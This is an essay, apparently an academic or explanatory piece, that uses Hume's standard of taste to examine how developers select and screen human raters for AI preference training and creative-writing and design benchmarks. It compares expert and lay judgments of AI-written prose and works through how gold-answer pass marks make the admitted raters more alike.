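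A reader should therefore consider which judges are like her. Stephanie Ross suggests that good critics fall into clusters with different sensibilities, and that we should follow those whose sensibility is closest to our own. Similarly, Nehamas says that to find a novel beautiful is to imagine a community of people whose lives it improves and to want to join them, without demanding that everyone else agree.

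*A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* objects that newcomers to an art don't yet know which group they belong to, and warns against relying on people just because they share our favourites. Members of a band's fan club can recommend similar bands, but their tastes in other music may differ in complicated ways, so someone who listened only to them might never discover Bach. This is a good objection to following other fans, but less of a problem for Ross, whose critics must also have Hume's marks of a true judge.

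### Whose advice predicts what people like?

Analytis and colleagues tested several ways of choosing advisers with their Bordeaux ratings. They had 25,907 ratings, for vintages from 2004 to 2018. The average critic had rated 53.3 per cent of the wines, and the average amateur only 4.7 per cent. Because people used different scales, the researchers converted each rating into the number of standard deviations above or below that person's own average. They then tried to predict each amateur's ratings:

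1. They hid ten of the amateur's ratings.
2. They used the other ratings to calculate how closely the amateur's taste correlated with everyone else's.
3. For each hidden wine, they found the most similar people who had rated it and averaged those people's ratings, usually giving more weight to the more similar ones.
4. They compared the ten wines in all 45 possible pairs, and counted how often the prediction favoured the wine that the amateur had rated higher.

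Suppose one adviser's ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with the amateur's, and another's have a correlation of 0.3. If the first rates a wine 1 standard deviation above average and the second rates it 0.5 below, the prediction is (0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or 0.5 standard deviations above average. The researchers repeated the test 1,000 times with different hidden wines. Guessing would get half the pairs right.

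Critics were better advisers than amateurs. Relying only on critics raised the share of correct predictions by more than 3 percentage points, or at least one more correct pair in 45, however many advisers the researchers used. Even the single most similar critic did better than several similar amateurs together. Adding more critics helped only a little, because they mostly agreed with one another.

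With five or more advisers, a mix of critics and amateurs gave the best predictions by a small margin. With fewer, the mix did worse than critics alone because it relied heavily on amateurs whose tastes only seemed similar. Two amateurs may have rated only a few of the same wines, so they can agree by luck and then disagree about the next bottle. This supports the warning about fan clubs.

The results also give Ross some support. Advice from critics worked better when the critics whose taste was closest to the amateur's got more weight, whereas advice from amateurs worked best with equal weights. But the weighting changed the results by less than 2 per cent. The best strategy also varied from person to person, and some amateurs did best with advice from other amateurs alone.

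Fame was a poor guide to whom to follow. The researchers calculated how much the method would rely on each person if everyone had rated every wine. Jeff Leve ranked first among the critics, while the better-known Jancis Robinson and Tim Atkin ranked relatively low. Some amateurs scored higher than most critics. In practice, the critics had about twelve times as much influence as the amateurs, largely because they had rated many more wines.

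These results give a wine drinker a reason to consult critics, but not quite the reason Levinson gives. The method predicted what amateurs already liked, not what they might learn to like. The critics may have done well because they were consistent and had rated many wines, which does not require especially fine taste. Famous labels may also have influenced both groups. Testing Levinson's claim would require randomly assigning people to follow either critics' advice or their own choices for a year or more, then comparing how rewarding they found the wines they drank.

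Critics may also be less useful in other arts. Analytis and colleagues cite an earlier study of films, in which recommendations based on thousands of amateurs were slightly better than those based on selected critics. They suggest this is because almost anyone can watch a lot of films, while tasting many wines is expensive. Detective stories are cheap, so the woman who likes them may do as well by asking other people who read a lot of them.

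## How are the people who rate AI writing and design selected?

Readers can drop a critic whose recommendations bore them, but people who ask an AI model for a poem have less choice, because the developer has already picked the raters whose preferences shaped the model. Some developers and research groups have published how they picked their raters, and several compared candidates' answers with their own.

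### How OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives an early and detailed account of how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to do what users ask. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. For each request, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Nearly half of the requests asked the model to generate text. One of the paper's examples asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal.

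The researchers chose the raters by four criteria:

1. Candidates flagged texts that might provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because they were violent or political. The researchers had flagged the same texts and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. Candidates ranked several outputs by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to delicate requests, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 7.
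4. Candidates said for which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could do this for many groups, but could not legally hire people by demographic group.

The researchers looked for at least 75 per cent agreement on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 for the written answers. They treated these figures as soft cut-offs and made the final choice subjectively.

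OpenAI's researchers thus used their own opinions as the standard for everything except the candidates' descriptions of themselves. Most of the screening concerned offensive or sensitive material, and only the ranking test concerned overall quality. The researchers also wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge in the paper that "we are aligning to our preferences".

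A cut-off of 75 per cent is fairly demanding for judgments like these. The raters who passed agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and researchers on an earlier project about summaries had agreed 73 per cent of the time. Some of OpenAI's researchers might therefore have failed a test based on a colleague's rankings, unless the screening examples were easier than the real work.

### Did the screening matter?

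OpenAI also hired a separate group of unscreened raters from the same two companies and kept their judgments out of the training data. These raters had similar preferences to the screened ones and greatly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. They agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the screened raters did.

This is good evidence that InstructGPT had not just learned the quirks of the people who trained it. It is weaker evidence that the screening made no difference, because GPT-3 was a weak baseline. In one of the paper's examples, somebody asks in French for a story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with three more requests for stories, none about a frog, while InstructGPT starts telling the story. People with very different tastes would agree about that pair, much as Hume expected them to agree about Milton and Ogilby. A harder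 test would have asked both groups to choose between two competent stories about the frog.

In another OpenAI experiment, raters compared outputs that were closer in quality. OpenAI divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of the raters left out 69.6 per cent. The small drop suggests that the raters had much in common. But OpenAI had screened these raters, so the experiment can't show whether unscreened people would have been equally predictable.

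We can't learn much about readers in general from either comparison. Nineteen of the raters answered a survey, and three-quarters of those nineteen were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22 per cent each, followed by Americans at 17 per cent. The held-out raters came through the same companies and may have had similar backgrounds.

### The usual procedure

More recent projects on writing and design follow roughly the same order, though not all of them report every step:

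1. The organisers recruit people with suitable credentials.
2. They train the recruits with a written guide and worked examples.
3. They test the recruits, often against gold answers.
4. They admit those who score above a threshold.
5. They monitor the raters' work and discard work that looks unreliable.

Some of these raters produce preference data for training, and others help build benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. A benchmark may affect more models than one company's training data does, because many developers can try to improve their scores on it.

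### Credentials

Raters should have a suitable level of education and excellent English, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). Recent projects on creative work have also required a relevant background. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters pick the better story continuation in each of more than 4,000 pairs, which were used to train a reward model for the Chinese company Alibaba. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 36 people with backgrounds in writing to rate AI-written texts. In *AUV-BENCH*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 professional designers to rate the look of web pages.

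*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025), published by the Russian company Sber, has one of the fuller accounts of how raters are selected. It describes POLLUX, a benchmark of 2,100 requests in Russian. The researchers looked for people with a relevant education, professional experience in their field and some knowledge of how AI models work. Those who qualified included active writers, screenwriters, journalists and practising lawyers.

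Universities and studios outside the project set the standard at this step when they decide who deserves a degree or which scripts are worth buying. Credentials are therefore decent evidence that people have practiced, but, as the wine judges showed, they aren't evidence of what people gained from that practice. A studio may also have bought a script because it expected the film to make money.

The Alibaba project shows how hard it can be to learn from credentials alone. The screenwriters recorded which story was better but not why, so Li and colleagues asked another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare the stories and explain its choice. They showed it each pair in both orders, and it agreed with the screenwriters both times on only about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third of the total. Because the screenwriters recorded no reasons, nobody can tell whether they noticed things that Gemini missed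 or whether some of their verdicts were idiosyncratic.

### The written guide

For *Beyond Correctness*, ByteDance's creative writing benchmark, raters scored each text from 0 to 3. A text got 3 if it showed real creativity and stylistic flair and was fit to publish, 2 if it was well structured but predictable, 1 if it followed a rigid formula, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed or off topic.

Before the raters read anything, the guide's scale already counts predictability as a fault. This settles an old question in criticism, which is whether a familiar idea in perfect form is better than a new one in rough form. Alexander Pope defined true wit as "What oft was thought, but ne'er so well express'd", and a rater who shares his taste might prefer the familiar idea.

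The raters learned the scale in eight hours of training. They practised on the consensus examples, discussed their disagreements as a group, and then completed a final round in which the researchers measured how well they agreed. Discussion helps people understand a guide, but it also makes their judgements more alike, so their agreement afterwards is poor evidence that they would have reached the same verdicts independently.

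The instructions given to raters can shape how an AI model behaves. OpenAI told its raters to favour answers that admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests that the instruction was partly to blame. OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater's preference between two answers could therefore change even if their taste did not.

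Some researchers write the rating guide with professionals. Deng and colleagues worked with three senior designers, each with at least five years' experience at leading internet companies. Their raters scored pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including colour, typography and layout, and looked at example pages to learn what the scores meant. The designers' experience gives the standard some authority, though designers trained at such companies may prefer similar styles.

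Some guides also list what raters should disregard. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents TasteBench, which covers visual design, brands, books and technology. Its experts decide which of two items is better made, more coherent and better suited to its purpose. They must ignore whether an item went viral, how many followers its maker has, how much controversy it caused and which platform it came from, and they see no popularity statistics. Developers may use clicks and similar signals for training or analysis, but the test's correct answers come only from the experts.

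Hume would probably approve of ignoring how many clicks a design got this month, and a rule against judging by popularity makes sense for a new poster. But applying the rule to Homer would exclude his lasting popularity, which is the evidence Hume starts from.

AI models now also help to set the standard. For RAVEL, Feng and colleagues collected professional writing as a reference for good work, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 score it, and dropped anything below 4 out of 5. People then compared the remaining texts with AI versions without knowing which was which, and in 10.5 per cent of cases the researchers replaced the professional's text with an AI model's. They later compared the preferences of their AI judge, which is given these reference texts, with those of the 36 human raters. On complete pieces of writing, the judge and the raters preferred the same text 92 per cent of the time, but only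 56 per cent when the judge had no reference text. The choice of references therefore matters a great deal.

### The exam

At Sber, the project picked a supervisor for each field based on expertise and experience. The supervisors wrote the exam and its gold answers, with comments. Before the exam, candidates studied texts that were clearly good, clearly bad or hard to score, with short notes on how to reason about the hard ones. To pass, they needed a "matching coefficient" of 0.7, which seems to mean that 70 per cent of their scores matched the supervisor's.

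Such a threshold separates stronger candidates from weaker ones more reliably when the exam is longer. Suppose the exam has 20 scores and a candidate needs 14 matches. Someone who agrees with the supervisor 60 per cent of the time in the long run has a 25 per cent chance of passing, and someone who agrees 80 per cent of the time has a 9 per cent chance of failing. With 100 scores and the same percentage threshold, the weaker candidate would pass only about 2 per cent of the time, and the stronger one would almost always pass.

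When a candidate's score differed from the gold answer, Martynov and colleagues had the supervisor read the candidate's comments to see how serious the difference was. This is better than relying on the score alone, because a candidate with an unusual verdict may have noticed something the supervisor overlooked. But the supervisor still decides whether the candidate's explanation is any good.

ByteDance tested its raters by asking them to write critiques, so there was no single correct verdict to match. A written critique shows how candidates think, which a multiple-choice exam can't do, but a candidate could have done badly by making a sensible argument that the researchers' guide didn't anticipate. The raters also answered a questionnaire about eight kinds of writing. Four raters judged the English texts, producing all 1,200 English preferences in the benchmark, and seven judged the Chinese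 texts.

TasteBench shows how gold answers can go wrong even when experts supply them. In a pilot with 250 pairs, three experts chose the better item, and a pair counted only if at least 60 per cent of them agreed. This rule excludes hardly any pairs, because when three people each choose one of two items, at least two must agree. A pair can fail only if an expert declines to choose.

Wu and colleagues found a worse problem when they audited their own data. The better item came first in 95.6 per cent of the pairs, so a candidate who always picked the first item would have passed a screening test made from them. A candidate who followed a clue in the file names would have scored 91.2 per cent. Shuffling the items and renaming the files easily fixes both problems, but the lack of difficult cases is harder to fix. The experts agreed completely about the books, brands and technology, and after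 shuffling, all five AI models in the pilot got every one of those pairs right. An exam made of such pairs might catch careless candidates, but it could not distinguish fine taste from ordinary taste.

### Monitoring and removal

Raters who had passed an exam still disagreed, more often about some qualities than others. For each quality, Martynov and colleagues report the average share of raters who gave the most common score. For most literary qualities only two raters scored each text, so this share is 1 when they agree and 0.5 when they don't. It averaged 0.90 for rhyme, which means the two raters gave the same score about 80 per cent of the time, and 0.76 for creativity, which means they did so about 52 per cent of the time. Two people using a three-point scale at random would agree a third of the time. The exam may have taught the raters to score rhyme alike because anyone can check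 a rhyme on the page, while creativity left more room for their own taste.

Strict selection also leaves fewer raters. Sber wanted more than two experts on each text but did not have enough of them. Its raters spent 24,447 hours on the project at an average of $10.73 an hour, or about $262,000. A higher pass mark selects raters whose answers are closer to the gold answers, but with fewer raters, each one's peculiarities have more effect on the result. Hume wanted both excellent judges and a joint verdict, and a fixed budget makes it harder to have both.

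For AUV-Bench, three designers initially rated each page. After quality control, Deng and colleagues kept the ratings of 44 of the 51 designers. Discarding a rater can change a page's score considerably. If three designers give a page 4, 4 and 1, the average is 3, but without the lowest score it is 4. The designer who gave it 1 may have been careless, or may have been the only one to notice that the page is hard to read. Methods that reward agreement can't distinguish between these cases either. Blind repeats, like those in Hodgson's wine tests, could help.

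ByteDance's researchers instead discarded pairs of texts, keeping a pair only if at least two of three raters preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. As with TasteBench, the agreement rule can exclude a pair only when some raters see no difference between the texts. The two rules remove many close cases. This makes the remaining preferences more reliable, but delicacy would matter most in close cases.

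### Selection steps and Hume's marks

None of these projects set out to find Hume's true judges, but their procedures overlap with his list.

| Selection step | Who sets the standard | Mark it most resembles | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking credentials | Universities, employers and clients | Practice | How much the person gained from experience |
| Asking about genres and showing good and bad examples | The organisers and their experts | Comparison | Kinds of work the organisers did not think of |
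| Asking for critiques and reasons | The authors of the guide | Good sense | Good reasons that the guide does not mention |
| Testing against gold answers | Researchers or supervisors | Delicacy, in part | Whether the rater feels the qualities as well as noticing them |
| Hiding popularity and telling raters to ignore it | The authors of the guide | Freedom from prejudice | Whether the rater is actually prejudiced |
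| Removing outliers | Quality controllers, often using other raters' scores | None, though it makes a joint verdict easier to reach | Whether the outlier was right |

Freedom from prejudice is the one mark of a true judge that none of these steps tests. Hiding a poster's popularity from experts prevents it from influencing them, but doesn't show that they would resist that influence if they knew how popular the poster was. Nor does it address prejudices against a style or a subject. OpenAI asked candidates which cultural groups they could judge for, but a prejudiced person may be confident in their answer. An organiser could instead test for prejudice by swapping the authors' names on texts, as Haverals and Martin did.

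The tests also don't measure the part of delicacy that is feeling, since a rater can mark down predictable plots without being bored by them. The other part, noticing small qualities, could be tested more easily than it is in these projects. Deng and colleagues deliberately damaged web pages, for example by spoiling the spacing or the colours, and produced 660 cases with 1,209 known flaws. They then asked AI models which of two versions was damaged, what kind of flaw it had and where the flaw was. The best model got all three right 24.7 per cent of the time. The same pages could be used to test human designers, much as the key tested Sancho's kinsmen.

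## Do expert and lay judges of AI writing reach different verdicts?

Screening raters is worth the cost only if those who pass judge differently from those who fail. OpenAI's screened and unscreened raters had similar preferences, but they were comparing InstructGPT with a much weaker model. In later experiments, trained writers and ordinary readers chose between passages that were closer in quality.

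### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the choices of 28 trained writers with those of 516 college-educated general readers. Nearly all the writers had completed or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree for American creative writers, at programs such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop.

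The same 28 people wrote the human passages, which were up to 450 words long and imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage they had twenty extracts from the author, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions. Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage on the same subject, without labels, and chose the better written one. In separate trials they saw the author's original as well and chose the passage closer to it in style. None of the writers judged their own work.

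This produced 150 pairs and 6,600 comparisons. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors by training it further on each author's complete works. Passages from the fine-tuned models produced another 90 pairs and 4,320 comparisons.

The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage, with the odds ratio in brackets. An odds ratio above 1 indicates a preference for the AI passage. Kappa measures agreement within a group, and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when everyone agrees.

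| AI passages | Question | Trained writers | General readers | Kappa, writers | Kappa, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted | Style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Writers chose the fine-tuned passage for quality 58 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 1.4 to 1, but the reported ratio is roughly the square of that. The other fine-tuned results follow the same pattern, so the percentages for the prompted models come from taking the square root of the reported ratios and converting the resulting odds. By this calculation, writers chose human writing nearly three times in four where Chakrabarty and colleagues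 report a six- to eight-fold preference for it.

Expert and lay judges differed most over the quality of the prompted passages, favouring opposite sides with a gap of 30 percentage points. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, and the gap between them on quality shrank to 12 points but remained statistically significant. All three models date from 2024, so the preference for human writing over prompted AI may not hold for the much stronger models available now.

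The general readers hardly agreed with one another about individual pairs. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.08 means they agree 54 per cent of the time, and a kappa of 0.67 means about 84 per cent. The general readers may have had more varied tastes, as the researchers expected, or they may have read less carefully. They earned about $15 an hour, while the writers got $75 for every ten quality comparisons. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two 450-word passages takes most people over three minutes. The researchers also required written reasons and checked them, which would have caught some careless readers but not all.

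Carelessness can't explain why general readers leaned towards the AI passages, because random choices would bring a group closer to 50 per cent. If some readers did choose carelessly, the careful ones could have had a stronger preference than the averages show. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 per cent preferred the AI.

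### The reasons they gave

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares the judgements of 28 expert writers and 131 lay judges. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair of human and AI passages, and the majority in each group decided its verdict. When the AI was only prompted, experts preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7 per cent of pairs and lay judges in 44 per cent. For style, the figures were 72 and 52.7 per cent. After the AI was fine-tuned, experts preferred its passage for quality in 62.2 per cent of pairs and lay judges in 68.9 per cent. For style, both groups preferred the fine-tuned AI about four times in five.

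The expert results are probably not new evidence. The number of experts, the pairs, the ethics approval and the agreement figures (0.41 to 0.67 for quality, 0.54 to 0.58 for style) match those of the earlier paper. The preference looks larger here because majority voting magnifies it. If three judges each independently choose the human passage 73 per cent of the time, the majority will choose it about 82 per cent of the time.

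Chakrabarty and Dhillon's further claim that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing is too strong for the prompted models. The lay majority chose the AI passage in 84 of 150 pairs, and a coin toss would give a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The results from the larger group of general readers make a small preference for AI more credible. They also suggest that 90 pairs were too few to detect the gap that remained after fine-tuning, which Chakrabarty and Dhillon found was not significant.

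The second paper's main contribution is its analysis of the judges' reasons. Lay judges often said that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow. When a passage moved them, they seldom explained how. Experts wrote longer explanations, 126 words on average against the lay judges' 79, and said more about the narrator's voice, the characters' motives, the imagery and the syntax. One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace is known for long sentences. In another pair, an expert praised a passage because its narrator's odd, internet-soaked voice revealed the character. A lay judge had to reread that passage and preferred the other, clearer one.

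Some weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers about AI passages they had preferred. One writer admitted judging mainly by readability, and worried about having picked the easier passage over the more distinctive one. Several lost confidence in their judgment. These second thoughts are weak evidence that their first verdicts were wrong, because learning that a passage came from an AI can itself lower people's opinion of it.

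### Earlier findings on poems and confident answers

The best-known earlier experiments on AI poems did not compare experts with lay readers. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people without expertise in poetry whether poems were by famous poets or by GPT-3.5. According to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), the participants were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly below chance.

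In Porter and Machery's second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on fourteen qualities, such as beauty and meaning. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Dorothea Lasky, and ChatGPT wrote the other five in the styles of other poets. Readers who knew nothing about the authorship gave the AI poems higher ratings on average. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the researchers' best guess at the reason was that the AI poems were easier to understand.

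The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied within days in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), whose title states his verdict on the poems. Many poets might agree, but Davis knew which poems were ChatGPT's. A fair test would have given the ten poems to poets and critics without saying where they came from, though most would recognise the Shakespeare.

In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the answers of the 230 people in Porter and Machery's second experiment who had to guess who wrote the poems. For each extra point they gave a poem for quality on the seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think that a human had written it, whether or not one had. Readers in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* made a similar mistake. They found the AI text easier to read in about 70 per cent of pairs, but tended to assume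 that the more readable text was the human one. Telling them the right answers partly corrected this.

A literary education may not help readers much in telling AI poems from human ones. For *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 32 humanities students and 18 graduates each read six poems. They thought a human had written 54 per cent of the human poems and 52 per cent of the AI ones. But the experiment tested only whether they could recognise an AI's work, which is a different skill from judging its quality.

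Lay raters can mistake a confident tone for accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, told AI models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked paid online workers to mark the errors. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Other workers rated the answers for overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed.

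The "experts" here were the researchers, who knew what they were testing. We can still say the workers were wrong, because facts can be looked up. It is harder to say that someone who prefers a clear story to a strange one is wrong. A reward model that learns from ratings like the workers' may reward confidence itself. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) lists misleading correlations of this general kind among the common problems of reward models.

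### When professionals disagree

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 creative professionals from 13 countries assessed AI-made advertisements, brand images, videos, web pages and desktop apps. They chose between pairs of outputs and rated each output from 1 to 5 for following the prompt, usability and visual appeal. They agreed most about whether an output followed the prompt and less about its visual appeal. One reviewer found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

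Agreement also depended on the stage of the work. Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the outputs identically. For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 for first ideas to 0.55 for finished designs, as reviewers turned to things they could check, such as whether the type was legible. For web pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33, because by the end all the pages worked and reviewers chose by personal preference. Five people ranking at random would score 0.2 on average, so 0.33 is not much agreement.

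Hopkins and colleagues conclude that AI developers should treat this kind of disagreement as real differences in taste rather than error. That is plausible for the advertising image, but a reviewer can also be inconsistent, as many wine judges are. To rule that out, the benchmark would need to have reviewers judge the same work more than once without knowing it was a repeat.

The benchmark includes no lay judges and doesn't cover writing, and its pattern only partly fits the MFA writers. They judged style by comparing a passage with an original, which is closer to checking it against a prompt than judging quality is. They agreed more about style than about quality when the AI was prompted, but after fine-tuning they agreed more about quality. Their shared training may have given them a standard of good prose that they could apply without a text to compare against.

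### What does the gap show?

Perhaps the MFA writers noticed more than the general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues used detection software to score how closely each passage resembled AI writing. The higher a prompted passage scored, the less the writers liked it, while general readers did not mark such passages down. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of this effect among the writers, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning. That fits the idea that the writers were noticing stale phrases, but most of the effect remains unexplained. It also doesn't show that general readers missed the clichés, since they may have noticed them and not minded.

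An experimenter could test whether the two groups notice different things or value different things by planting clichés in a passage, like the key in Hume's story of the wine cask, and asking both groups to underline them. If lay judges found as many as the writers did but still liked the passage, the difference would be in what they value. If they found fewer, the experimenter could point out the rest, see whether they changed their minds, and then test them on new passages without help. Chakrabarty and Dhillon did something slightly similar before their interviews, when they sent the writers other judges' reasons and asked whether they agreed. They did not try this with lay judges, whose responses would be more informative.

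The writers may instead have learned a house style. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who traces how the slogan of American writing programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Two of their experts criticised the same passage, an imitation of the French writer Annie Ernaux, for explaining too much. They may have been right, but someone who had learned to show and not tell would make the same criticism, and Ernaux's own books often explain feelings about class directly.

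The writers' high agreement doesn't show whether they perceived the same qualities or had been taught the same preferences, because either would produce it. They were all 25 to 35 and lived in the United States. Repeating the experiment with self-taught novelists, romance editors and critics from other countries would help. If these groups also disliked the prompted passages for the same reasons, shared teaching would be a less likely explanation. Loyalty to fellow MFA writers is already unlikely, because the writers preferred the fine-tuned AI to their colleagues' work.

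They may also have marked the prompted passages down because they suspected an AI had written them. The passages had no labels, but detection software identified 97 per cent of the prompted ones and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones, and experienced writers may have noticed similar clues. The experimenters could have checked this by asking readers, after each verdict, to guess whether a human or an AI wrote the passage. As the poems show, though, a reader who dislikes a passage may decide for that reason that an AI wrote it, so the guesses alone wouldn't show whether the suspicion or the dislike came first.

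Finally, the experts and lay readers may have been reading for different purposes. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked which passage was better written overall and left readers to decide what that meant. Someone who reads to relax may think writing is good if it's easy to read, while someone who teaches fiction may look for a voice they haven't heard before.

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, show that readers' verdicts can depend heavily on how they understand the question. They paired ten prize-winning short stories with GPT-4o stories on the same themes and asked 101 people which story in each pair was kitschier. People who took kitsch to mean emotionally charged writing chose the AI story 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those who took it to mean bad art. Readers generally enjoyed the AI stories more, so a reader could, without contradiction,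 judge the same story both more sentimental and more enjoyable. Raters can't record both judgments if they are asked only for an overall preference.

Researchers could test whether purpose explains the gap by randomly assigning writers and general readers to choose either the passage they would rather read on a train or the one that deserves a prize. If writers and general readers agreed when given the same purpose, the gap could be explained without assuming that either group has better taste. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) comes closest to this test by comparing human and AI translations of 15 recent novels in both immersive and close reading. Readers often preferred the version they believed to be human, and their preferences varied mostly by book. But a way of reading is not quite the same as a purpose, and a test of the gap would also have to compare trained and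 untrained readers.

Hume thought that showy writing soon becomes tiresome, so he would want the general readers to read the passages again. An AI model's smooth, familiar sentences might become tiresome in the same way. If general readers moved towards the writers' verdicts on a third reading, without hearing the writers' reasons, their first choices would seem to reflect haste more than a difference in taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues could test this with the passages they already have.

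## Does selecting raters by gold answers repeat Hume's circle?

Trained writers and general readers often prefer different passages, so a developer who decides which of them may become raters has partly decided which passages will win. Developers often decide by comparing candidates' answers with gold answers. When the questions are matters of taste, this procedure resembles the circle that critics find in Hume's essay:

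1. Good output is the output that qualified raters prefer.
2. Qualified raters are the people who prefer the output that somebody has already called good.

Kivy's circle has no starting point, so it can't settle a dispute between Ann, who admires only Milton, and Bea, who admires only Ogilby. Screening differs because it starts from gold answers that somebody wrote before any candidate arrived. If that person admires Milton, Ann passes and Bea fails. This settles the dispute, but only by relying on the taste of someone nobody has tested, so we still face Hume's question of how to tell true judges from pretenders.

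### Where the parallel holds

Many gold answers have nothing to do with taste. Suppose a user asks for a fourteen-line poem about the sea that never uses the word "blue". Anyone can count the lines and look for the word, and a rater who accepts a thirteen-line poem has made a mistake. So has a rater who accepts a factual error. Grammar is nearly as clear-cut, but poets sometimes break a rule on purpose, and then a rater has to decide whether the result works.

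*A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) describes a screening test that avoids the circle. Before rating videos that explained a scientific paper, raters had to answer at least seven of ten background questions about it correctly. The researchers could write those questions without knowing which videos were good. But Zangwill's question remains, because people who know the background may not be the best judges of an explanation. A beginner, for example, might notice a missing step sooner.

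The circle can also arise outside art. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark about social norms, screened 350 candidate raters partly on whether they could identify the best actions and justifications in a scene, and a third passed. To mark such a test, an examiner needs a view about which actions are best.

Creative requests usually mix taste with requirements anyone can check. If someone asks for a wedding speech of under 200 words that mentions the groom's dog, raters can check the length and the dog, but they may disagree about whether the speech is funny. A candidate whose overall choice differs from the gold answer may have miscounted the words or may have a different sense of humour. Organisers can avoid Hume's circle for much of the exam by scoring the checkable requirements separately.

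### What a pass mark does

Suppose half the applicants share the test-setter's taste and match 85 per cent of the gold answers. The other half are just as careful but have different taste, and match 65 per cent. The exam has 20 pairs of texts, and the pass mark is 16.

By the formula used earlier for the triangle test, about 83 per cent of the people who share the setter's taste will pass, and about 12 per cent of the others. The two groups are equally large, so the share of admitted raters who have the setter's taste is

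0.830 ÷ (0.830 + 0.118)

or about 88 per cent. A higher pass mark makes the raters more alike:

| Pass mark | Pass rate, setter's taste | Pass rate, other taste | Admitted raters with the setter's taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 98% | 42% | 70% |
| 16 of 20 | 83% | 12% | 88% |
| 18 of 20 | 40% | 1% | 97% |

We assumed that both groups were equally careful, so raising the mark from 16 to 18 would only select raters who agree more with the setter. An organiser might mistake them for better raters.

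The effect on the AI model can be large. Suppose the setter's group always prefers plain prose and the other group always prefers ornate prose. Unscreened raters would split evenly, and a reward model trained on their choices would score the two styles about the same. With a pass mark of 16, 88 per cent of the admitted raters prefer plain prose, and under the usual formula the reward model would score plain prose about two points higher. The developer would then train the AI model to write plainly for everyone, including the half of the population who prefer ornate prose.

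Screening also raises agreement. Two unscreened raters would agree on about half of these pairs, while two admitted raters would agree on about 78 per cent. The exam produces this increase, but an organiser might mistake it for evidence that the raters had found a real difference in quality.

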